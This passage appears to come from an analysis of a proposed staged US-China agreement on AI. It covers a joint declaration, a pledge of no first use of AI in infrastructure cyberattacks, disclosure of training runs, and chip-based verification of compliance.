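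They also say that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They argue that leaders would find it once they understood the danger, and they sketch stages for getting there. In the first, the US and China would issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start research on verification. Next would come confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. In the third stage, the two countries would negotiate limits and test ways to verify each other's compliance by checking how chips are used.

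The strictest proposal also starts weak. In the early stages either government could stop disclosing and lose little, so the plan relies on each step making the next one more attractive. Verification work is the most useful part of those stages, because it would remain valuable even if the governments became less willing to cooperate. A tested method for showing that a data centre is not training a banned model would make a mutual limit less risky for both countries, whenever they became willing to discuss one.
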